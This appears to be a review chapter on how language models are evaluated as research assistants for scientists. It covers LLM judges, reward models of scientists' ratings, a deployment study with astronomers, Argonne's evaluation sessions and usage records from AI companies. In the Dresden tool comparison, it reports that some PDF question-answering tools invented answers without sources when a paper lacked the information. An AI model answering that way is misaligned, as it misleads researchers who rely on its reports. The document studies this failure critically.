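If a language model could predict scientists' judgements, testers could evaluate each new model without recruiting anyone. Zhao and colleagues tested this on 2,000 SciArena votes that had a clear winner. They showed each LLM judge the question and both answers and asked it to pick the better one. The best judge, o3, matched the human vote 65.1% of the time and the weakest 57.5%, while guessing would give 50%.

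A judge with 65% accuracy could still rank models correctly if its errors were random and it made enough comparisons. A model that scientists prefer 60% of the time would win about 53% of the judge's decisions, so testers would need about 11 times as many comparisons to detect its lead as they would with scientists' own votes. However, if the judge favours a certain style, it will consistently favour the models that write that way, and more comparisons won't correct the bias.

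Bao and colleagues also found weak agreement between LLM judges and scientists on research ideas. When three LLM judges rated the ideas on the scientists' scale, no correlation with the human ratings exceeded 0.35, so the judges' scores accounted for at most about 12% of the variation in those ratings. The judges gave most ideas similar scores, somewhat above the middle of the scale. One possible reason is that reviews written by models concentrate on technical validity, with less attention to novelty than in expert reviews, according to evidence cited in *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026).

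The researchers then used the ratings to train a reward model, a model that learns to score outputs as people would. It started from Qwen3-14B, a fairly small language model, and learned from pairs of ideas that the same scientist had rated differently. For each pair and dimension, training reduced the quantity

loss = −log σ(Δ − λ*m*)

Here Δ is the reward model's score for the idea the scientist rated higher minus its score for the other, and *m* is the gap between the scientist's two ratings. The function σ turns any number into a probability, and λ sets how much the gap matters. When λ is zero, this is the Bradley-Terry model again, applied to ideas instead of language models.

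The table shows how often each method picked the idea that the scientist had rated higher.

| Method | Novelty | Feasibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| New reward model, biology | 69% | 62% | 67% |
| New reward model, social science | 64% | 62% | 67% |
| Skywork, an existing reward model | 49% | 53% | 55% |
| o4-mini Deep Research, choosing between two ideas | 61% | 59% | 61% |

For comparison, Bao and colleagues calculated that two reviewers of the same pair of conference papers agree on which is better 61% of the time. The reward model does better than that, but its task is different because it predicts one person's preferences and receives that person's own hypotheses as part of its input, while conference reviewers compare whole papers. The o4-mini judge came close to 61%, although LLM judges' choices changed when the researchers swapped the order of the ideas or reworded the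 question.

The reward model shows that scientists' taste is partly predictable. But the ratings it learned from also reflect their preference for familiar ideas, so an idea generator trained with this model might propose what scientists already think.

### Ideas before and after execution

A stricter test of a research idea's rating is whether it predicts how the idea turns out when someone carries it out. *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024) collected the ratings needed for such a test. More than 100 researchers in natural language processing (NLP) wrote ideas or reviewed them without knowing whether a person or a model had produced them. The reviewers judged the model's ideas more novel than the experts' but slightly less feasible.

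In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) had 43 researchers carry out ideas from that study. Each researcher chose topics and was randomly assigned an idea within them, from either an expert or an agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They could change details of the experiments but not the proposed method. They spent 103 hours on average and each wrote a four-page paper. Then 58 reviewers scored the results out of 10 without knowing where the ideas came from.

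| Criterion | Experts' ideas, before | Experts' ideas, after | Model's ideas, before | Model's ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The model's ideas initially scored higher than the experts' ideas on all four criteria, but their scores fell significantly more and ended up lower on all four. With only 43 projects, however, the final difference could be due to chance, so the study does not show that the model's ideas were worse.

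Initial scores were also poor predictors of which ideas within each group would turn out well. The correlation between overall scores before and after execution was −0.09 for the model's 24 ideas and 0.16 for the experts' 19. With samples this small, the true correlations could be as high as about 0.3 and 0.6, and disagreement among reviewers would weaken any measured correlation. Still, a strong relationship looks unlikely, at least for the model's ideas.

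Looking for reasons, Si and colleagues found that reviewers of the original ideas often assumed the method would work, while reviewers of the finished projects could see the results and also noticed missing comparisons with other methods and high computing costs. Some of the model's plans were impractical. One reviewer was excited by a proposal to have native speakers of several languages rate the outputs, but the researcher who carried out the project used an LLM judge instead to save time and money, and a later reviewer criticised the lack of human evaluation. Researchers replaced human evaluation in this way for six of the model's ideas, but excluding those ideas did not change the main result.

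How the agent chose its ideas may also have contributed. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), the agent generated 4,000 short ideas per topic, removed duplicates and ranked the rest in a tournament. Picking the most impressive few out of thousands favours ideas that seem better in writing than they are.

The ideas were all about prompting language models, and the agent used a model from 2024. A newer model might propose better ideas, and experts in another field might predict results better. But neither possibility is a reason to treat a high rating as evidence that an idea works.

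### Liking an answer and being helped by it

A vote records what a scientist thinks on reading an answer, but much of the benefit or harm comes later. Suppose the student with the dye problem compares a clear, well-cited explanation of the dilution with a shorter reply that includes a warning that the dye clumps at high concentration. A student who has never heard of clumping may vote for the first reply and then waste a week on faulty measurements. Thumbs-up buttons in research tools have the same weakness if people press them before using the answer.

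Votes between two models also don't show whether a scientist would do better with either model than with none. A model could win every vote and still save no time if a literature search would have found the same papers just as quickly. Four researchers who each tried SciArena for an hour rated their likelihood of continuing to use it 7 to 9 out of 10, but nobody measured whether it improved their work.

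Carrying out every idea would be too expensive for routine testing. In Si and colleagues' study, pay alone came to about $2,660 per project, and each review of a finished project cost $50. It would be cheaper to ask voters some weeks later whether they had used the answer and whether it had proved correct. Votes are likely to be most reliable when voters can check the answer immediately, for example by opening a cited paper, and least reliable for ideas that take months to test.

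## Studies of scientists using a deployed research assistant

Researchers can also give scientists a working assistant, record what they ask it over several weeks, and interview them about the answers. Hyk, McCormick and colleagues did this with astronomers in *From Queries to Criteria* (2025), then used what they learned to build a benchmark. They followed the order that Liao and Xiao recommend, studying users first and then designing tests that take fewer resources to run.

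### A literature bot for astronomers

The assistant was a bot in Slack, a workplace chat program, at the Space Telescope Science Institute, which operates space telescopes for NASA and has more than 150 science staff. Of the 43 people who signed up, 35 used the bot, sending 368 queries between 29 May and 24 June 2024. They could write to it privately or in a shared channel, rate any answer with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and add comments. *Designing an Evaluation Framework for Large Language Models in Astronomy Research* (2024) set out this plan before data collection began.

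The bot used retrieval-augmented generation:

1. Software compared the query with 300,000 astrophysics papers posted online up to July 2023 and picked the five closest in meaning.
2. It put the abstracts and conclusions of those papers into a prompt, together with the query.
3. GPT-4o wrote an answer of at most 100 words with citations. Its instructions were to reply "I cannot answer" if the query had nothing to do with astronomy or none of the papers helped.

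In early trials, the team gave the model the full text of each paper. The model often cited the wrong work because it drew on the references in a paper's introduction instead of the paper's own results, so the team switched to abstracts and conclusions. Such choices affect every answer a user sees, but a benchmark that tests GPT-4o alone does not measure their effect.

### What the astronomers asked

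Hyk and colleagues sorted the queries by inductive coding, deriving the categories from the queries instead of fixing them in advance. Four coders, two of them astronomers, first labelled some queries separately, then agreed on a scheme while working through 100 together. At least three people independently labelled each remaining query, and the majority decided its label.

The coders' agreement, corrected for chance, was only 0.51, so the shares below are approximate. The last two columns give the shares of answers with more thumbs up than down and with more thumbs down than up. The remaining answers had no net rating.

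| Query type | Example | Share of queries | Rated up | Rated down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specific fact | The most massive known spiral galaxy | 33% | 31% | 28% |
| Deeper knowledge | The most promising subfields for new discoveries | 21% | 39% | 25% |
| Literature search by topic | Recent papers on globular clusters with several populations of stars | 14% | 8% | 49% |
| Broad description | What separates a brown dwarf from a low-mass star | 13% | 52% | 6% |
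| Stress test | Why rocky planets have cores made of "silicone" | 7% | 27% | 27% |
| The bot's abilities | What sort of questions it can answer | 5% | 28% | 16% |
| Procedure | How to sharpen radio images with a given method | 2% | 56% | 11% |
| Specific paper or author | Three papers by a named person | 2% | 0% | 56% |
| Unresolved topic | Whether the planet TRAPPIST-1b has an atmosphere | 2% | 75% | 0% |

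Scientists most often asked for specific facts (first row), which gives some support to closed-form benchmarks. Broad descriptions take a paragraph to write, but they also have correct answers, so answer matching might work for some of them. However, in more than a third of the queries, scientists asked for a synthesis, an opinion or a list of papers, which exams rarely require.

The ratings also varied greatly with the type of query, although the model and the retrieval software stayed the same. Among answers with a net rating, users approved of 90% of the broad descriptions, 61% of the answers on deeper knowledge, 53% of the specific facts and 14% of the topic searches. A score for factual accuracy would not have shown that the bot was nearly useless for finding papers on a topic. The team had not designed it for that job, and astronomers already have good search engines for it. The figures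 for the rarest types mean little, since 2% of the 368 queries is only seven to nine.

Users rephrased an earlier question 22 times. Of the bot's original answers that were rated, 73% got a thumbs-down. Rephrasing could therefore signal a failed answer even when the user leaves no rating.

### Testing a tool and relying on it

The team invited 19 participants to an interview and 11 accepted. Nine said they had asked about things they already knew, mostly in their own speciality. One astronomer, for example, checked whether the bot could find an answer in a paper the astronomer had recently published. Some asked questions with no clear answer. Others tried to trick the bot, for instance by checking whether it would pick up an April Fool's paper about the star Wolf 359.

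Only three participants described queries that came from real needs. One had heard an unfamiliar concept in a discussion group. Another had just sent a student some references and wanted to see whether the bot could find better ones.

Astronomers who ask about their own speciality are well placed to catch mistakes, but they learn nothing from answers they already know. The 368 queries are therefore better evidence of how astronomers test a new tool than of what they would ask after relying on it for a year. Hyk and colleagues expect users to adapt to a system's strengths over time, although during these four weeks people kept asking for papers despite the poor results.

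### Five criteria

The interviews produced five criteria. For four of them, the team also suggested measures that software could compute.

| Criterion | What the astronomers looked for | Suggested automatic measure |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretation of the query | The bot works out what an incomplete question means | Same answer to differently worded versions; closeness to an expert's answer |
| Correctness | Accurate terms; relevant, recent citations that support the text | Match with a key; comparison with citations chosen by experts; software that checks whether a source supports a claim |
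| Hedging | Doubt where doubt is due; a reason for each refusal | Words such as "maybe" and "definitely"; closeness to an expert's answer |
| Specificity and clarity | An informative answer instead of a generic one | Closeness to an expert's answer |
| Broader impact | Time saved, new papers discovered, effects on research and society | None; needs user studies |

One interviewee described a question about the typical radius of a cluster of 10¹⁵ solar masses. An astronomer would know that a cluster this massive must be made of galaxies, not stars, but the bot did not answer until the user specified this. Writers of exam questions remove such ambiguities because reviewers would otherwise dispute the answer key.

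On correctness, one astronomer worried most about a relevant citation with a wrong summary, which is harder to notice than a missing reference. Eight of the 11 brought up hedging. They disliked confident errors and were frustrated that the bot often refused to answer without explaining whether the question was off-topic or the papers did not cover it. On specificity, one said of an answer, "I'm pretty sure this answer is accurate, but doesn't really tell you anything".

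The broader impact criterion comes closest to capturing how much the model helps scientists compared with working without it. One astronomer stopped using the bot after realising that it saved no work, while another enjoyed discovering unfamiliar papers. Broader impact is also the only criterion for which Hyk and colleagues found no measure that a benchmark could include.

### How much closed-form questions cover

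Hyk and colleagues argue that closed-form questions can represent only some queries of one type, those asking for specific facts, and can measure only a narrow part of one criterion, correctness. Their data support the claim about query types well, at least for this group of users. The criteria came from the interviews, so they also have better support than a list drawn up by benchmark designers.

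Closed-form questions could measure slightly more than the argument implies. A tester can record a model's confidence along with each answer, as HELM did to measure calibration, or include questions with no valid answer to see whether the model declines. Testers can also reword a question and check whether the answer changes. A team at Argonne National Laboratory similarly wrote the same molecule in different notations for chemistry tasks, and the accuracy of two GPT models generally fell. These additions would partly measure hedging and interpretation, but they would not show whether a paragraph is too generic to be useful or whether its citations support it.

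A larger gap in the argument is that exam questions can cover little of what astronomers use the bot for and still be good predictors. As with the block-stacking test for factory workers, they might predict which of several models astronomers would find most helpful. The study could not test this because it used only one model. A test would require running the bot with several models and comparing users' ratings with the models' exam scores.

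### A benchmark of forty real questions

The team then used its findings to build a small benchmark. Seven astronomers chose queries that suited their expertise, wrote an answer to each and searched the literature for supporting papers, usually two to five. Each question took about 30 minutes, so all 40 took roughly 20 hours of expert time. One astronomer then read all the questions and answers as a further check. The questions keep their original wording, including any vagueness.

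Hyk and colleagues describe the selection as following the distribution of the queries, but the match is loose.

| Query type | Share of all queries | Share of benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Specific fact | 33% | 55% |
| Deeper knowledge | 21% | 22% |
| Broad description | 13% | 17% |
| The other six types | about 32% | about 6% |

The benchmark therefore leans towards questions that existing sets already cover. It includes almost no topic searches, which made up 14% of the queries and received the worst ratings of any common type. The imbalance may arise because experts can write model answers more easily for factual questions than for trick questions or requests for the latest papers. Free-form answers with references are still an advance on a letter or a number, because testers can judge both the text and the sources.

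An LLM judge (GPT-4o mini) scores a system's answer from 0 to 1 by comparing it with the astronomer's. The team tested the judge on the bot's original answers, which users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down. The correlation between the judge's scores and these ratings was 0.82, and the team concluded that automated scores on the benchmark strongly indicate user satisfaction.

### What the correlation can support

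A correlation of 0.82 is high for a procedure that requires so few resources. If all 40 answers had ratings, the 95% interval would run from about 0.69 to 0.90. The interval would be wider if some answers lacked ratings, which is likely because about four in ten answers to factual queries in the full data had no net rating.

Refusals could account for much of the correlation. A reply of "I cannot answer" will get a very low mark from the judge and probably a thumbs-down from the user. Ten such replies and 30 answers whose marks varied slightly around 0.7, unrelated to their ratings, could produce a correlation above 0.8. The judge would then be able to spot refusals but not to tell an excellent answer from a mediocre one. Recalculating the correlation without the refusals would show whether this is the case.

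Even if the judge can tell good answers from mediocre ones, the correlation covers answers from only one system. It shows that the judge can tell which questions the bot handled well, but choosing between models requires comparing different systems. The invented figures below show how the two kinds of comparison can give different results.

| | System A: judge's mark | System A: net thumbs | System B: judge's mark | System B: net thumbs |
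|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | 0.9 | +3 | 0.8 | +4 |
| Question 2 | 0.7 | +1 | 0.6 | +2 |
| Question 3 | 0.3 | −3 | 0.2 | −2 |
| Average | 0.63 | +0.3 | 0.53 | +1.3 |

Within each system, the judge's marks correlate perfectly with users' thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings, but the judge ranks A above B and the users prefer B. This could happen if B gave better reasons for its refusals or cited better papers. The judge's instructions list accuracy, completeness, relevance, coherence and conciseness as criteria, but not hedging or citations, both of which mattered to the astronomers.

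Hyk and colleagues also scored an upgraded bot with better retrieval and new prompts. Its answers scored 0.2 to 0.3 points higher on average, but the team reports no user ratings for it, which would have shown whether astronomers noticed the improvement.

With 40 questions, the benchmark can detect a gap of that size but not a small one. If the difference between two systems had a standard deviation of 0.25 across questions, the average difference would have a margin of error of about 0.08, too large to distinguish two leading models that differed by 0.03. The team plans to expand the set to 100 questions, which would reduce the margin to about 0.05.

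### Whose thumbs, and how much they mean

All the participants had PhDs, worked at one institute in the United States and had volunteered for a study of an AI tool. The study included no students, amateurs or astronomers with no interest in AI. Even in this small group, recent PhD graduates rated the bot significantly more favourably than the others did and asked more questions designed to test it. A group with more senior astronomers might have rated the same answers differently.

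The ratings were not fully independent either. Of 345 emoji reactions, 29% came from someone other than the person who had asked the question, and all but one of the interviewees mentioned reading colleagues' queries. People also advised each other on how to phrase questions. Hyk and colleagues see this as a promising way to evaluate a tool together, and it resembles how a research group would use such a tool. But seeing a colleague's thumbs-down may make an astronomer more likely to add another.

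*Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools* (Haddad, Bareket and colleagues, 2026), a later and much larger study, raises doubts about using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to measure usefulness. It analysed the logs of Asta, a literature assistant from the Allen Institute for AI. Users rated fewer than 2% of Asta's reports, and clicks on links to papers were a better predictor of whether they returned. The astronomers in the earlier study rated a far larger share of answers, probably because they knew they were being studied.

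Clicks are an ambiguous measure of usefulness, since a person may open a paper because the summary was good or because it was too vague. Haddad and colleagues also found requests that do not fit easily into the astronomers' nine types, such as help interpreting the user's own results or drafting a methods section. A benchmark built from one tool's queries may therefore need rebuilding for another tool.

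### Argonne's sessions with researchers

Argonne's EAIRA methodology combines multiple-choice questions, open questions that experts grade, and two kinds of evaluation in which researchers work with a model. Its open questions on atomic layer deposition show that grading on several criteria can reveal weaknesses that don't show in an average quality score. Seven experts gave the answers an average quality of 3.7 out of 5, but 36% of the questions received at least one below-average mark.

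In a lab-style experiment, an expert brings a research problem and guides several models through the stages of solving it, using the same prompts for each. The expert comments on every reply and grades each model from A to F, where A is the level of a human assistant. The Argonne team first did this with three computing problems: one unsolved, one with a solution that the models had probably seen in training, and one whose solution had appeared only months before. The three experiments took about 20 hours of interaction and produced about 250 pages of tests and analysis. The team later added one problem from chemistry and one from biology, with more precise grading rules.

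The recently solved problem was about checkpointing, which means saving a copy of a language model during training in case the hardware fails. Saving normally slows training down. The solution depends on noticing that the values to save do not change during most of each training step, so software can copy them during that time. GPT-4o needed five prompts to reach this insight, while the newer o1-preview, with some added instructions about science, needed one.

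Counting prompts measures usefulness better than marking a final answer, because each prompt takes up the scientist's time. But this comparison covers only one problem, and both the model and its instructions had changed. The expert also knew the solution, so the prompts may have steered the models towards it, which couldn't happen with an unsolved problem. Perplexity Pro, which searches the web, did much better than the others on several steps, but it may have found the published paper. Using the same prompts for every model makes the comparison fairer, but a scientist at work would adapt each question to the last reply.

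Argonne's first attempt at the field-style method was a one-day session in November 2024, although the method is meant for routine work. Researchers brought their own problems to o1-preview and then filled in a short questionnaire. The session produced 180 conversations.

| Researchers' judgement | Share |
|---|---|
| Such models are very important or critical to the team's success | 82% |
| They improve productivity noticeably or significantly | 59% |
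| They compare with a PhD student or postdoctoral researcher | 51% |
| Their solutions are strong or exceptional | 50% |
| Their solutions are notably novel | 21% |

The gap between the first and last rows suggests that researchers valued the model for something other than new ideas. *Exploring the Capabilities of the Frontier Large Language Models for Nuclear Energy* (2025) describes a similar pattern among teams who tried models on their own problems. The models helped them summarise literature, plan workflows and write first versions of code, but were weak on novelty and technical accuracy. However, the 59% who saw a gain in productivity were giving an impression after one session, and nobody measured how long the same work would have taken without the model. The 82% figure may reflect hopes for AI in general more than what happened that day.

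The questionnaire could not show which scientific skills were weak, so the Argonne team had an LLM judge score 125 of the conversations on 29 skills. The team chose Llama 3.3 70B as the judge because it outperformed other open models on several benchmarks, including GPQA. They treat the results as a proof of concept that people still need to check, partly because language models tend to score more generously than human reviewers. Until people check them, the results depend on the assumption that a model with good benchmark scores can judge research conversations.

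A larger session of the same kind followed in February 2025. OpenAI's *The First-Ever “Scientist AI Jam Session”* reports that about 1,500 scientists at nine US national laboratories put more than 20,000 prompts to the company's models on over 4,000 research questions. *Researchers Put Frontier AI Models Through Paces to See What Sticks* (2025), from the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, one of the nine, quotes several enthusiastic participants and mentions a planned report on the findings. The event shows that laboratories can gather data from such sessions on a large scale, but it adds little evidence about how useful the models were because neither account gives ratings.

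### The Dresden benchmark of research tools

Dathe, Hoffmann and Mangold of Dresden University of Technology tested finished products instead of models in *Useful for Exploration, Risky for Precision* (2026). They examined five tools that answer questions about uploaded papers and five that search for literature.

For the question-answering tools, a rater gave each product fixed prompts about five psychology papers, compared the replies with answers prepared in advance and scored them from 1 to 5. Besides accuracy, the measures covered what a reader of papers would need: whether the reply addressed the intent of the question, whether the tool reported when a paper lacked the information, whether it could compare several papers, and whether the passages it highlighted supported its answer.

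| Tool | Meets the intent | Admits missing information (one paper / several) | Compares papers | Highlights the right passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humata | 3 | 1 / 1 | 2 | 2 |
| AskYourPDF | 3 | 1 / 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ScienceOS | 3 | 1 / 1 | 3 | 3 |
| PDF.ai | 4 | 5 / 5 | 1 | 1 |
| ChatPDF | 3 | 5 / 4 | 3 | 3 |

The team set every tool to use GPT-4, so differences between the underlying models cannot explain these results. When a paper lacked the answer, two of the five tools usually indicated this, while the other three supplied one from elsewhere without giving a source. A researcher could not use any GPT-4 benchmark score to decide which of the five to trust on this point.

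The tools' highlighting was poor throughout. Some marked whole pages or reference lists, and PDF.ai highlighted passages even when it had given no answer. Accurate highlights would let a reader check a claim in seconds, but Dathe and colleagues point out that without them, searching the paper oneself may be quicker. The tools' summaries of papers were mostly good, so Dathe and colleagues recommend using them for a quick overview and not for extracting details.

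The team asked each literature-search tool one question, whether people with borderline personality disorder differ from healthy people in how they pick up others' emotions. A team member had searched the literature on this topic before. The rater counted a source as usable if it existed, was scientific and peer-reviewed, and fitted the question. The team then asked each tool the same question again to test whether it would find the same sources.

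| Tool | Sources listed | After removing duplicates | Usable | Overlap between two runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| You.com | 82 | 23 | 19 | 17.6% |
| ChatGPT | 17 | 9 | 7 | 25.0% |
| Perplexity | 71 | 68 | 15 | 11.8% |
| Consensus | 50 | 50 | 14 | 28.0% |

DeepSeek listed no sources because the prompt did not explicitly request any. The overlap is the Jaccard index:

overlap = sources found in both runs / sources found in either run

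This measure makes the tools look slightly less consistent than a reader might expect. If two runs each find 20 sources and share eight of them, the index is 8/32, or 25%, although 40% of each list reappears. If their lists were also equal in length, Consensus would repeat about 44% of its sources and Perplexity about 21%. Both figures are still far too low for a systematic review, whose authors must be able to show that another search would find the same papers. The inconsistency matters less to someone who wants a few papers to start with.

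The evidence behind these results is limited. Only one person rated each tool, so a strict rater could make a tool look worse. The raters had bachelor's degrees in psychology and sociology. The literature search covered one question, with two runs per tool. The rater could not ask follow-up questions, although most researchers would have told DeepSeek to list its sources. The measures reflect what researchers need, but no researcher used the tools in a current project.

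### Realism and repeatability

The studies differ in how closely they follow real work and in how easily someone could repeat them with the next model.

| Evaluation | Who sets the tasks | Who judges | Cost | Repeatability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyk and colleagues, deployment | Astronomers using the bot | The same astronomers and their colleagues | Four weeks, 35 users, 11 interviews | Low, since users ask new questions each time |
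| Hyk and colleagues, benchmark | Astronomers' earlier queries | LLM judge with experts' answers | About 20 hours of writing, then very little per model | High |
| Argonne, lab-style | An expert with a research problem | The same expert | About 20 hours for three problems | Moderate, since the prompts are fixed but an expert must grade again |
| Argonne, field-style | Researchers with their own problems | The researchers, then an LLM judge | One day for each group of participants | Low |
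| Dathe and colleagues | The evaluation team | One rater per tool | Several part-time days per tool | Moderate, since the prompts are fixed but marks depend on the rater |

Liao and Xiao take their account of this trade-off from the social scientist Joseph McGrath. They also describe a range of methods from research on explainable AI, ranked by the resources they need. The most demanding has people do real tasks with the finished application, a less demanding one has them do simplified tasks, and the least demanding uses a formula in place of people's judgement. The correlation of 0.82 is a check of a less demanding method against users' ratings, though for only one system. Most science benchmarks lack such a check.

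*chATLAS* (Egan, Elliot and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that particle physicists use to search more than 30,000 internal documents of the ATLAS experiment at CERN. Its developers tested it on questions and answers that software generated from the documents, which let them compare many designs. One combination of changes more than doubled how often the right document ranked first for the most technical source. But a question generated from a document always has an answer in the collection and tends to share the document's vocabulary, so this test cannot show how the assistant responds when a new student uses the wrong term or asks about something nobody wrote down. The astronomers' real queries include such cases, but each answer required half an hour of expert time.

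Repeatable tests also go out of date. A reference answer from 2024 about whether a planet has an atmosphere may be wrong after new observations, and the judge would mark down a model that gave the newer result. Someone has to keep revising the answers, which offsets part of the effort the tests save.

A stronger test of the astronomers' benchmark would run several models behind the same bot and assign each query to one of them at random. The team could then see whether the 40 questions or an existing exam better predicted which model users preferred. With four models and 368 queries, each model would answer 92, and users would rate perhaps 55 of those answers. Two models' approval rates would have to differ by about 19 percentage points for the team to distinguish the difference from chance, so comparing models with closer approval rates would take several institutes or several months. Measuring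 usefulness as well as preference would also require some of the astronomers to do comparable work without the bot.

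## Usage records and surveys of scientists

Critics of closed-form benchmarks say that exam questions leave out most of what scientists want from a model. The astronomers' queries only partly supported this claim, since a third were requests for specific facts. But those queries came from 35 people using one bot. In autumn 2026, three AI companies published much larger records of how scientists use their products.

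### Three sets of records

In *Science at the Frontier* (2026), a study for OpenAI, Liao, Shan and Chatterji analysed over half a million research messages from 1,819 academic scientists with free access to ChatGPT, and surveyed 251 of the scientists. To protect privacy, software sorted the messages by activity and the researchers saw only the labels. Reading and learning made up 28% of the average scientist's messages, and writing and communication 27%, according to 智东西's *科学家拿AI干什么？OpenAI新报告揭秘* (2026), a Chinese technology report. Scientists followed up on about a third of their requests by asking the model to clarify, check or revise its output.

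*AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, draws on about 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini and a survey of more than 600 scientists. To isolate scientific work, the researchers removed leisure and educational use, kept only the occupations in which most research takes place, and then used a classifier to exclude non-scientists in those occupations. According to *LLMs and the Organization of Scientific Work* (2026), data analysis and modelling made up 42% of the interactions and research communication 14%.

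Anthropic's *AI for scientific discovery* (2026) covers 207,049 research sessions from August and September 2026. Of these, 128,914 took place in the general Claude apps and 78,135 in Claude Code, a tool that writes and runs programs. A language model assigned each session to one of 7,262 research tasks. *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (박, 2026), a Korean summary, reports that the model chose the right task for 69% of 5,000 artificial transcripts and the right field for 83%. About three in ten task labels may therefore be wrong, although the main correlations hardly changed when the team kept only sessions with high-confidence labels. Data analysis was the largest category, with 33.7% of sessions in the Claude apps and 48.1% in Claude Code. The most common task in both was drafting a manuscript.

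The companies' figures differ partly because their users and categories differ. Axios's *OpenAI wants to be a scientific research partner* (2026) reported in January that analysis and calculation were the least common use of ChatGPT among scientists and engineers, whereas analysis is the most common use of Gemini and Claude. The records therefore do not show whether scientists in general use models more for writing or for analysis.

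### What exam questions leave out

The table compares the main activities with MMLU, GPQA, Humanity's Last Exam and LAB-Bench. Its percentages are shares of messages for ChatGPT, of interactions for Gemini and of sessions for the Claude apps.

| Activity | Recorded share | Closest exam content | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading and learning | ChatGPT 28% | Established facts; finding facts in papers (LAB-Bench) | Explaining a paper to a particular reader, over several messages |
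| Writing and communication | ChatGPT 27%, Claude 32%, Gemini 14% | None | Drafting, editing, replying to reviewers |
| Data analysis | Claude 34%, Gemini 42% | Calculations with given numbers; reading figures (LAB-Bench) | Untidy data, choice of method, code that has to run |
| Data gathering | Claude 12% | Looking up facts in databases (LAB-Bench) | Collecting and cleaning a dataset |
| Ideas and hypotheses | Claude 4% | Choosing among given hypotheses | Proposing an idea or improving the user's own |

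The clearest gap between use and testing is in writing. It accounts for more than a quarter of use in two of the three records, but none of the four question sets includes writing a paragraph for a paper. For the other activities in the table, the question sets test only part of the work, usually the part that comes after someone has defined the problem. They also score only the model's first answer, so they don't measure how well it responds to the follow-up messages scientists often send.

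The subjects differ too. Computer science, engineering and medicine have the largest shares of sessions in the Claude apps, according to 박, while GPQA covers biology, physics and chemistry. MMLU and Humanity's Last Exam cover a much wider range of subjects.

The usage records show that exam questions are not a fair sample of what scientists ask. Exam scores might still predict how well a model does the work that exams leave out. The records don't show whether they do, because none of them compares how much models with different scores helped.

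Matching a benchmark to these percentages would only partly solve the problem, because frequent tasks are not always the important ones. Anthropic also surveyed 528 scientists, mostly active AI users in the life and health sciences. They ranked generating ideas and hypotheses as most important for research results, ahead of data gathering, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026). Yet this work accounted for only 4.2% of sessions in the Claude apps, compared with an estimated 7.1% of research time. The classifier may have labelled some idea generation as something else.

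In the OpenAI study, 68% of scientists sent at least three messages about developing research ideas. 智东西 reports that about 36% of these messages asked ChatGPT to improve an existing idea, while 23% asked it to propose research questions. A test in which a model invents hypotheses from scratch would therefore miss the more common request.

### Does use follow ability?

Business Science Daily's *AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) sums up Anthropic's findings as scientists using AI most where the model "already performs well", but Anthropic did not measure how well Claude performed these tasks. It compared use with a language model's ratings of how capable AI should in theory be at each one. The summary therefore overstates the support for defenders of benchmarks, because it suggests that scientists notice ability and respond to it.

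Tasks in the top fifth of the ratings made up about twice as large a share of Claude app sessions as of researchers' time, and about four times as large a share of Claude Code sessions. Scientists hardly used Claude for tasks in the bottom fifth, which includes most physical work. Much of the pattern could therefore come from the difference between computer work and bench work. Data gathering, for example, often involves patients or samples, and it takes up an estimated 28.6% of research time but only about 12% of sessions.

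The ratings also compare tasks rather than models, so they could be correct even if scientists gained nothing from switching to a model with a higher benchmark score.

### Reported savings and growing backlogs

Scientists surveyed by Codreanu and colleagues said that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average, most of which they put back into research. In the OpenAI survey, scientists estimated that the same work at the same quality would have taken nearly twice as long without AI. They estimated that coding would have taken almost three times as long and developing ideas twice as long (许, 2026, *58万条ChatGPT消息揭示科学家如何使用AI*). About 45% said that having to check or correct the output limited its value.

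When only some research tasks get faster, the whole project speeds up by a smaller factor. Suppose every task became 1.9 times as fast except data gathering, which takes 28.6% of the time. A project that used to take 100 hours would then take 28.6 + 71.4/1.9 ≈ 66 hours, making it about 1.5 times as fast. The gain would be smaller still if the project had to wait for an instrument or for cells to grow.

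Codreanu and colleagues found signs of such bottlenecks. Hall reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that about 44% of the scientists said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages of research, such as experiments and data collection. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown. A laboratory with a long backlog gains little from another plausible hypothesis and more from good advice on which to test first. LabBench found models weak at that kind of decision.

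### A worked example of net time saved

Time saved on drafting is only the first term in the calculation:

net time saved = drafting time saved − checking time − expected cost of undetected errors

The last term is the average number of undetected errors multiplied by the time lost to each one. "Drafting" here means producing a first version of anything, including code and summaries.

Hall quotes Codreanu as saying that 89% of the scientists who save time spend more than a tenth of the saving on checking AI outputs, and that 46% spend more than a quarter. A hypothetical biologist saves seven hours a week on drafting and spends a quarter of that, 1.75 hours, on checking. The model produces ten pieces of work a week, each with a 5% chance of containing a serious error. Checking catches 80% of these errors, so an average of 10 × 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.1 errors a week get through. If each leads to 20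 hours of repeated work, the biologist loses an average of two hours a week to errors, and the net saving is 3.25 hours.

| Case | Drafting time saved | Checking | Expected cost of undetected errors | Net saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As described | 7 h | 1.75 h | 2 h | 3.25 h |
| No checking | 7 h | 0 h | 10 h | −3 h |
| Each undetected error costs 60 hours | 7 h | 1.75 h | 6 h | −0.75 h |
| Error rate falls from 5% to 2% | 7 h | 1.75 h | 0.8 h | 4.45 h |
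| Output is easier to check | 7 h | 0.5 h | 2 h | 4.5 h |

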